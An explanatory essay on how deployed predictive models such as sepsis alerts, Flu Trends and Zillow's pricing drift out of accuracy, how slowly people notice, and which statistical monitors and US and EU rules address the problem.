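Zillow learned that it had overpaid for houses when it could not sell them for what they had cost. Nurses in Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts. A graduate student compared Google's flu estimates with the official figures and charted the difference. In the table below, the wait is the time from when a model's output went wrong (or from general release, for the Epic sepsis model) to the first known response or publication. Someone may have noticed earlier and left no record.

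| Case | Who noticed | Their signal | Outcomes arrive after | Wait | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters, early 2000s | Mail users | Spam in the inbox | Hours | Same day | Plain to every user |
| Electricity forecasts, 2020 | Grid forecasters | Metered demand | A day | Days | Grid operators |
| Instacart's stock model, 2020 | Engineers | Share of ordered items found | Hours | Days | Instacart |
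| Sepsis alerts in Michigan, 2020 | Nurses | Too many alerts | Days | 3–4 weeks | The hospital's researchers |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Staff, then bank analysts | Houses worth less than Zillow had paid | 3–6 months | About 4 months | Bank analysts, then Zillow |
| Flu Trends, 2009 | Google's engineers | Official flu figures | A week or two | About 5 months | Google |
| Credit scores, 2020 | Federal Reserve economists | Scores rising in a recession | 2 years | About a year | The economists |
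| Flu Trends, 2011–13 | Outsiders | Official flu figures | A week or two | About 17 months | Outsiders |
| Penn's cancer model, 2020 | The university's researchers | Deaths | 6 months | About 2 years | The researchers |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Researchers at customer hospitals | Patients' records | Days | 1–3 years | The researchers |
| Veterans' risk score, 2019–20 | Researchers | Hospital admissions and deaths | 3 months | About 5 years | The researchers |

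Slow outcomes account for only part of the waiting. A hospital usually knows within days or weeks whether a patient had sepsis, and the outcomes for the veterans' score were complete after three months. Where people responded within days, as at the grid operators and Instacart, somebody was already comparing forecasts with results as part of the job. In most of the slow cases the outcomes existed, but there is no sign that anyone routinely set them beside the scores. (Google did so after each flu season, but by a measure that made the errors look small.)

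The economists questioned credit scores about a year before the two-year outcomes were due. They could do this so early because they knew a law had changed what lenders reported.

Companies were more willing to discuss failures that an outside event had caused and that they had begun to fix, as Instacart, the grid operators and, in 2009, Google did. Outsiders publicised the later flu overestimates and the Epic model's weak results, and bank analysts revealed Zillow's losses shortly before the company did. There are too few cases to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the companies' incentives.

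### False alarms, missed cases and who has to deal with them

People seem to notice false alarms sooner than missed cases. The nurses' complaints led to a pause within a month, while the rise in missed deaths at Penn took about two years to be published. The numbers involved also make false alarms easier to notice. At the rates counted in 24 American hospitals, a ward of 30 patients would have gone from about three sepsis alerts a day to about six in the first wave, and each alert interrupts somebody. At a cancer clinic like Penn's, about seven of every 100 patients would die within six months, and the model would have missed three of those deaths before the pandemic and four during it. No doctor could detect one extra miss per 100 patients, especially six months late.

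The nurses noticed that the extra alerts gave them more work, but many of those alerts may have been correct.

The veterans' score is a clear counterexample, because its thousands of extra false alarms were discovered only in 2025. The model flagged a fixed share of veterans each year, so staff had no more names to work through than before and could not have told from the length of the list that more of the people on it were healthy.

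Flu Trends is also an exception to the pattern that false alarms are noticed sooner. Google replaced the model about five months after it began to underestimate the pandemic, but the overestimates that began in 2011 lasted far longer. An overestimate resembles a false alarm, but these didn't send anyone to check on a patient. The first winter was also mild, which kept the gaps between estimated and actual flu levels small.

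Users immediately notice spam that a filter misses because it reaches their inbox, but a legitimate email that the filter blocks may sit unread in a folder. Instacart likewise heard within hours about items that its app wrongly offered, but not about those it wrongly hid.

People generally notice the type of error that creates work for someone or changes a figure someone is accountable for. In hospitals, that is usually the false alarm. Zillow noticed errors in both directions, because underestimating prices left it short of houses and overestimating them lost it money.

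### Fifteen years of outages at Google

Engineers at Google kept a long record of failures in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, the programs that gather data, train a model and deliver its predictions. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews the pipeline's outages, drawing on 10 to 15 years of experience. Most of the outages, 60 out of 96 according to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022), had little to do with machine learning itself. Typical causes were a scheduler that ran jobs wrongly or a program that incorrectly joined data from several sources.

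In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, attributes 30% of the causes in the same record to machine learning itself and 40% to distributed systems, in which many computers share a job. Huyen's count leaves up to 38% for machine learning, so the two probably classify some causes differently.

This is not evidence that drift is a minor problem, because an outage gets into the record only when somebody opens an incident. When a scheduler crashes, the pipeline stops and an engineer has to restart it, but a model that has slowly gone out of date keeps running. Underwood, who co-wrote the review, made much the same point a year later in *ML Outage Fable* (2021), writing that model quality is hard to monitor and so "many incidents are detected first in public".

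According to McGlohon, predictions get worse without safeguards until users stop trusting them, but a developer watching a quality dashboard may notice a poor figure and step in before many users have seen the bad predictions.

### Colleagues, angry phone calls and spoiled stock

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build, run or oversee models at banks, online shops and technology companies. In five of the groups, teams relied on other people's informal judgements to tell whether the output was right. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and others mentioned waiting for "an angry phone call".

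Six of the seven teams tracked their models' predictions, for example to see whether the share of positive answers had jumped, but only three mentioned tracking accuracy. Teams found several faults by accident. One noticed that its model had started to process fewer cases, and found that an input was arriving empty. Another discovered after a few months that a filter in its own code had been throwing away a quarter of its data. A third noticed a rise in false positives and spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing it to a changed setting several steps upstream.

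Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. Two groups avoided this problem by deliberately not acting on predictions for a small share of cases. Two others said that regulation or business risk prevented them from doing so. A hospital could hardly withhold treatment from patients it believes are in danger, which is one more reason to run a model silently before acting on its predictions.

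Some companies find out from their financial results. An executive told Huyen about a model, built by consultants over six months, that forecast how much of each grocery item his company would need. A year after the model was installed, the company's results worsened. Because of the forecasts, it was ordering too much of some items, which expired, and too little of others, which sold out. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts became too inaccurate to use. This is one executive's account and includes no figures, but it shows how long a company can take to react even when ordering too much and ordering too little both lose it money.

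Surveys suggest that such gaps are common. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and 70% had encountered problems in a running system, most often with the model's performance. Some of the other 30% may have had good models, but more than half of all respondents had three years' experience or less, and a team that does not monitor its model would also report no problems. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring.

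Monitoring tools also produce false alarms. Many of Naveed and colleagues' respondents complained of extra work, and some reported alert fatigue. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* and recorded bad habits that included "muting alerts" and "waiting it out". An engineer who mutes a noisy alert is more likely to miss the next real failure.

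### How many hospitals check

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a US government survey, that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their record systems in 2024. Of the hospitals using them, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most. After installation, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models, and 58% had done so for all or most.

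When asked whether their hospital checked its models after installation, 18% of respondents answered "don't know", which seems to leave only about 3% who said no. The survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is watching the models, doctors are unlikely to be told promptly about a problem.

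Other reports give much lower figures for 2023. A University of Minnesota summary says that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, whereas Chang and colleagues report 80% and 73%. Both use American Hospital Association data from 2023 and mention 2,425 hospitals. The lower figures probably count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. By that standard, Chang and colleagues report 63% for accuracy and the same 44% for bias.

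Even the lower figures may overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024, and those that take little interest in their models may have been less likely to answer. A hospital that checked its sepsis model only once, a month after switching it on, could still truthfully report evaluating it after installation. That check would have exposed a model that never worked there, but not one that got worse two years later.

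According to Healthcare Dive, local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. Hospitals that buy a model because they have no data scientists also have few people to test it.

### Incident reports that have no place for drift

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 such reports for the years 2010 to 2023, linked to 823 devices that use machine learning.

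A blood glucose monitor and a machine that identifies bacteria together account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The four product codes with the most reports add up to 82% in the paper's table, which contradicts its statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. A separate study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports for only 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined.

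A device with no reports may be working well, or its users may have given up on it. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool for sorting emergency patients that doctors find useless. The doctors ignore it and don't think to report a malfunction. A large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a device is bad, either. Some of the reports about the glucose monitor described users' own mistakes, such as using an expired test strip, and both deaths in the database turned out to be unrelated to the device.

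A more serious problem is that each report describes one event. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the model may still be well calibrated, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. But no single case shows this, so a nurse or doctor who sees one patient at a time has nothing to report.

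Gradual decline in a model's performance, without an identifiable victim, falls outside the FDA's adverse event reporting system, and still did in October 2026, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). The scarcity of drift in the FDA's database is therefore no evidence that the more than 1,500 machine-learning devices the agency had authorised by then are still performing well. Babic and colleagues go further and conclude that concept drift and covariate shift can't be reported at all, because neither counts as an adverse event. That may be slightly too strong, since a maker that traced a serious injury to a drifting model would presumably have to report the injury.

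### Why people stop looking

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have long known that people are poor at watching for rare faults. When people search images for a target, they miss it more often if it seldom appears. Users of a model that is nearly always right get very little practice at spotting its mistakes.

People are even less likely to notice a system's failures after it has worked well for a long time. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in a simple flight simulation. Participants had to steer, manage fuel and monitor engine gauges. Software was supposed to deal with engine faults but missed some. For some participants, the software caught the same share of faults throughout. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. Participants whose software stayed the same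 noticed 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose software kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants did well with either kind of software.

People with three jobs to do gave less attention to the one that seemed to be working without them. That is usually sensible, so laziness is a poor explanation for the result. A nurse using a sepsis model also has plenty of other work, and the model's behaviour seldom changes from one week to the next.

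The nurse is also worse off than the people in the simulator, who could have seen each fault by looking at the gauge. A wrong risk score looks like a right one, so even constant attention would not reveal the error. Finding such an error requires a second source to compare with the prediction, such as the electricity meter, the shopper at the shelf or the official flu figure. Somebody also has to make the comparison, which nobody did aboard the *Royal Majesty*. People who need a machine translation usually can't check it, and Huyen mentions some who use wrong translations without knowing it.

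Doctors can use their own judgement of the patient as a partial check on the model. This works best against false alarms, because an alert prompts them to look at the patient. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert, and a doctor who has come to rely on alerts may take that as reassurance.

### The failures nobody found

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because researchers can study only the failures that somebody found. Babic and colleagues compare this to crime statistics, which record arrests but not crimes that led to no arrest.

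The problem affects the comparison of false alarms with missed cases. Suppose 100 models begin to raise too many alarms and another 100 begin to miss cases, and people find out about 60 of the first group but only 10 of the second. Excessive alarms will then look six times as common as missed cases in the published record, although the two are equally common. The waits in the table are probably too short as well, because the table leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet.

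The known cases also come disproportionately from places with researchers. Michigan and Penn had staff who could test a model and wanted to publish the result. Small independent hospitals rarely have such staff, so a model that fails in one of them may never appear in a journal. Fewer independent hospitals use predictive models, though (37% in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems). Companies have even less reason to publish. The banks in the focus groups described their faults only on condition of anonymity.

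There is also a bias in the other direction, because models that work as expected seldom get written about. A collection of failures therefore can't show how often models fail. To measure that, researchers would have to start from a complete list of models in use and test every one. The hospital survey comes closest because it starts from hospitals rather than failures, but it covered only whether hospitals check their models, not what they find.

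## Automatic monitoring and the rules that ask for it, 2019 to 2026

Software can do some of the monitoring that nurses, colleagues and a graduate student did by chance. The simplest monitors compare predictions with outcomes once the outcomes are known. Others compare new inputs with old ones, or compare several models' predictions for the same cases. These can raise an alarm much sooner because they don't wait for outcomes, but they miss some harmful changes and flag some harmless ones.

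### Checking predictions once outcomes arrive

The basic rule, set out by Guan and colleagues, is to choose a measure of accuracy, record its value when the model is tested, and raise an alarm if it later falls below that baseline by more than a set margin. The invented hospital could use positive predictive value, with a baseline of 47% and a margin of 15 points. The alarm would correctly go off during the virus, when the value is 14%, and after sepsis halves, when it is 30%. It would also correctly stay silent when the neighbouring clinic sends its patients and the value is still 47%.

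The margin has to allow for chance, which matters most when there are few outcomes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next year, and so should expect five defaults. If customers default independently, chance alone will produce ten or more defaults about 3% of the time, so the bank might set its alarm at ten. But if the true risk had doubled to 10%, the bank would still have a 45% chance of seeing fewer than ten defaults and missing the change after waiting a year. With 1,000 customers, an alarm at 64 defaults would give false alarms about as rarely and would almost never miss the doubling.

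### The population stability index

Banks don't want to wait a year, so they also check whether current customers resemble the ones in the training data. Their usual tool is the population stability index, which du Pisanie and colleagues call something of an industry standard. It sorts cases into categories and adds up one term for each:

index = Σ (*a* − *e*) · ln(*a* / *e*)

Here *e* is the category's share of the old data and *a* is its share of the new data. Both factors have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the index is zero only if every share is unchanged.

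In the fever model's training records, 17% of patients had fever and 83% did not. While the virus circulates, the shares are 57% and 43%, so the index is 0.40 × ln(0.57/0.17) − 0.40 × ln(0.43/0.83), or about 0.75. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives a common rule of thumb in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one.

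| | Share with fever | Index | Usual reading | Score for fever | True risk with fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus adds 400 fevers | 57% | 0.75 | Substantial change | 47% | 14% |
| Sepsis halves | 13.5% | 0.01 | No substantial change | 47% | 30% |
| Fever doubles at the same risk | 34% | 0.16 | Small change | 47% | 47% |

The index gives the correct result for the virus. But it raises no alarm when sepsis becomes half as common, even though the score is then wrong, and it raises a mild alarm when fever becomes twice as common, even though the score is right.

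Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.009 would catch the halving of sepsis, but the alarm would also go off if a few colds raised the share of patients with fever from 17% to 21%. A test of statistical significance could replace the rule of thumb, but such tests become more sensitive as the data grow. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new patients, a standard test would flag the drop in fever to 13.5%. With 100,000 of each, it would flag a rise from 17% to 17.5%, which is too small to matter in practice. Du Pisanie and colleagues conclude that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but that large samples also cast doubt on significance tests. Chance also affects the index. In the 2022 simulation, the researchers shifted the data so that the index would be close to 0.25, and it fell below that cutoff in 27.5% of the simulated datasets.

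Even a large, genuine change in the index does not show what caused it. Suppose a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file. Each file now has one more recent enquiry, so a scorecard rates everyone as riskier although nobody's risk has changed. Risk can also change while the inputs stay stable. When rising prices reduce what overdue customers can afford, the inputs to a scorecard that predicts which of them will pay may not change for some time.

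Different causes can set off the same drift alarm, and an engineer needs information from outside the data to tell them apart. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose logs suddenly show fewer visits from young customers. If the site has run an advertising campaign aimed at older people, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has drawn the young customers away, the model needs retraining. If a database change has corrupted the logs, somebody has to repair them.

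### Statistical tests on images

The index works on categories, but a photograph has thousands of pixels and no obvious categories. In experiments from the late 2010s, Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of detecting changes in small images. The best method overall ran the deployed model on old and new images and tested whether the distribution of its outputs had changed. It detected large changes 54% of the time with 20 new images, but it needed 10,000 to detect small changes at the same rate. Removing some or all of the images of one type, which is a label shift, was among the hardest changes to detect.

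The tests also flagged harmless changes. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new ones showed them from the other side. The tests correctly reported a difference, but the model recognised the objects just as well as before. The tests even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes leaned at slightly different angles.

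To find out which changes did harm, the researchers trained another model to tell old images from new ones, then checked the original model's answers on the images that most clearly looked new. Somebody still has to label those images correctly, but they make up only a hundredth to a thousandth of the whole sample.

### Models that disagree

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases, where the data constrains their predictions, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. A rise in disagreement may therefore be a better warning of model failure than a change in the inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M based on this idea.

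1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer holds a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. Its official answer comes from averaging over that range.
2. They take a small batch of familiar cases and draw 5,000 alternative versions of the model from the range. For each version, they work out the share of cases where it disagrees with the official answer, and they record the highest share. They repeat this 1,000 times with different batches.
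3. Once the model is in use, the monitor calculates the same figure for each batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the figure is in the top 10% of those recorded in the previous step.

By design, about one check in ten on unchanged data will give a false alarm, so the hospital would get about five a year from weekly checks.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, a new set of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from a different hospital. The table gives the share of checks that raised an alarm.

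| New cases per check | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Other monitors sometimes did better than D3M. A simple test, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new, raised an alarm 98% of the time with 50 heart patients but only 4% of the time on the photographs. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did better than D3M in most of the small batches. But Detectron needs the original training data and some new training at every check. D3M needs neither, so it suits a hospital that can't keep old patient records on hand.

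Nguyen and colleagues kept training new copies of the monitor until ten had false alarm rates below 10% on familiar data, and these results include only those ten. A hospital could apply the same filter before switching a monitor on. Even so, results from small batches of heart patients varied widely between copies.

The researchers also used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict deaths within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 hardly got worse through 2021, despite the pandemic, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and afterward added patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Accuracy fell, and every monitor detected the change. Many monitors can detect a change that large, but fewer avoid false alarms when a model is still working, so the first result is more useful.

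The theory behind D3M is weaker than its test results. The proofs cover an idealised version and assume that the right answer for each input has not changed, which rules out concept drift. The paper also defines harmful change by disagreement between models, so it needs a further step to show that more disagreement means less accuracy. That step requires disagreement between two models to rise by at least twice the size of the shift. But a shift that replaces 10% of the cases can raise the share on which two models differ by at most 10 percentage points, so no shift can meet the condition. The reverse does hold under the paper's assumptions, because if accuracy falls, some equally good model must disagree more with the deployed one. The theory therefore does not guarantee D3M's low false alarm rate under harmless change, which is a finding from experiments. The paper also proves that D3M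 will miss some harmful shifts however many new cases arrive, though this is less likely if the original model is accurate.

The fever model shows how disagreement can mislead. Both of its scores are below 50%, so its more likely answer for every patient is "no sepsis". D3M draws each alternative answer at random according to the probabilities, so an alternative would disagree with that answer for a share of patients roughly equal to the average score: 10% in the training records, 28% during the virus, 8% after sepsis halves and 18% after fever doubles. This estimate leaves out differences between the versions' weights. With enough patients, the monitor would make the same two mistakes as the stability index.

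### Replaying a change on old cases

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not how much accuracy the model has lost. In October 2026, Leest and colleagues, whose music-streaming experiment showed how badly estimates of that loss can fail, proposed recreating the change in old cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a faulty lookup now loses the age of 60% of subscribers. The engineer deletes 60% of the ages in the old data and fills the gaps as the live system does. The engineer then gives more weight to old subscribers who resemble current ones, judging resemblance only by inputs the fault has not affected. The model scores these altered cases, and comparing its predictions with the known outcomes gives an estimate of its current accuracy.

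In tests where data went missing from the streaming records, accuracy estimates that assumed nothing had changed were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Reweighting alone reduced this error to 4.9 points, and recreating the fault as well reduced it to 3.0. For a model of loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

The method had mixed results in a simulation of 12 weeks of use. In the sixth week, profile lookups were failing for many subscribers, but the tests correctly showed that repairing them would barely help. In the ninth, the tests correctly identified an error in currency units as the most valuable repair. But the estimate missed a sudden, large drop in the model's accuracy in the eighth week, the worst of the 12. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers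 could not establish. Outcomes arrived after 37 days, so the data that would have exposed the problem was still more than five weeks away.

The researchers had inserted the faults themselves and, in most of the tests, assumed that engineers had identified all of them. A real company would probably know about only some of its faults. There is little evidence from real use for any kind of monitor. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 publications that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in a live system.

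### Two worlds with the same inputs

Better software can't remove the main limitation, because different changes in the world can produce identical inputs. At the invented hospital, a smaller outbreak of the virus, with 170 extra fevers instead of 400, produces the same temperature readings as the arrival of the clinic's patients, so the stability index is 0.16 in both cases. But the true risk for a patient with fever is 24% in the outbreak and 47% after the clinic's patients arrive.

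Any monitor that works only from the patients' temperatures is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases. Adding the model's scores, or the answers of other models that use the same inputs, doesn't help, because they are all calculated from those temperatures. A monitor that catches the virus 90% of the time will therefore raise a false alarm 90% of the time when the clinic sends its patients. If the hospital allows a false alarm at most 5% of the time in the clinic's case, the monitor will catch the virus at most 5% of the time.

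A model's scores can become wrong even if its inputs don't change. Suppose 170 of every 1,000 patients still have a fever, but a new vaccine prevents half of the sepsis among them. The stability index would be zero, but the model's score of 47% would be twice the true risk.

Monitors that don't use outcomes avoid this problem only by assuming that one world is impossible. D3M's theory assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, which rules out both the virus and the vaccine. That assumption may be reasonable, but it has to be based on knowledge of the hospital because it can't be confirmed from the inputs.

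The hospital can usually tell which scenario it is in from a small number of outcomes. If it reviewed the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients with fever, it would expect to find about 24 cases of sepsis in the clinic scenario and 12 in the virus scenario. Concluding that it was in the clinic scenario if there were at least 18 cases, and in the virus scenario otherwise, would be right about 95% of the time in either one. For many models, regularly checking the outcomes of a small random sample may be more useful than elaborate monitoring of the inputs.

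### When a useful model spoils its own training data

Retraining a model after an alarm often helps. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models predicting deaths stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually, a pattern that suits occasional retraining. But if people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes used to train the next version.

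Suppose nurses at the invented hospital respond to every fever alert with early antibiotics and prevent 60 of the 80 sepsis cases that would have followed. The charts now show sepsis in 20 of the 170 patients with fever. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes records a fall in positive predictive value from 47% to 12% and in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67. It raises an alarm, although the fall is due to the cases that the model's alerts helped prevent.

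If the hospital retrains the model, the score for fever falls to 12%, below the 20% threshold. The alerts stop, the nurses stop giving early antibiotics, and all 80 patients get sepsis again. The next retraining restores the score to 47% and the cycle repeats, much as the retrained spam filter alternated between two states. Patients do worse in every second period, although each version of the model is accurate on the charts it was trained on.

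Recording who got antibiotics would not be enough to fix this. To learn what happens without treatment, the model needs data on feverish patients who weren't treated, and there are none if the nurses follow every alert. The hospital could keep using the records from before it installed the model, but those go out of date, and it can hardly withhold treatment on purpose to collect new ones. Some nurses will ignore some alerts, and their patients provide a little evidence. But nurses probably ignore alerts mostly for patients who look well, so that evidence would make fever seem safer than it is.

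Retraining can also make a model worse at cases it used to handle well. Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model updated on recent patients can become worse at recognising rare conditions or groups of patients. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases into the new data or by freezing parts of the model. Even then, an updated model needs as much testing as a new one.

### What American regulators ask for

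The FDA's system for reporting harm from medical devices does not cover a gradual loss of accuracy, and in 2026 the agency asked how to fill that gap. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and requested comments on several topics, including monitoring after a device reaches the market. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments. In October, the agency made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

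The agency has also begun to pay for monitoring. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's blog post from December, reports a new contract for tracking AI devices in use and notes that regulators have had no central way to track the performance of the more than 1,600 authorised devices. None of these steps requires manufacturers to measure a device's accuracy after selling it. The discussion paper concerns generative AI, whereas the models that failed in hospitals were older kinds of predictive model.

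### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's written rules go further. The AI Act, published in July 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use such systems must monitor them and tell the supplier about risks. The high-risk list includes models that judge whether a person is creditworthy, but excludes those that detect financial fraud.

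These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Parliament said in a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), that the changes keep the law's main provisions. They also postpone the high-risk rules. Parliament's research service gives the current dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it last updated in October 2026. The rules for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover will apply from 2 August 2028. (The timeline says that the EU adopted the amendments on 29 May 2026. That looks like a mistake, because Parliament approved them in mid-June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.)

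One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law, so the standards will largely determine what monitoring means in practice. The Act's general wording does not settle, for example, whether a lender could monitor only the population stability index. The lender would be collecting data about its model, but it could miss a change in how often borrowers default.

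The 2024 text also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using a credit model from before December 2027 without these duties as long as it made no significant design changes, even though a model that nobody updates is the kind most likely to go out of date.
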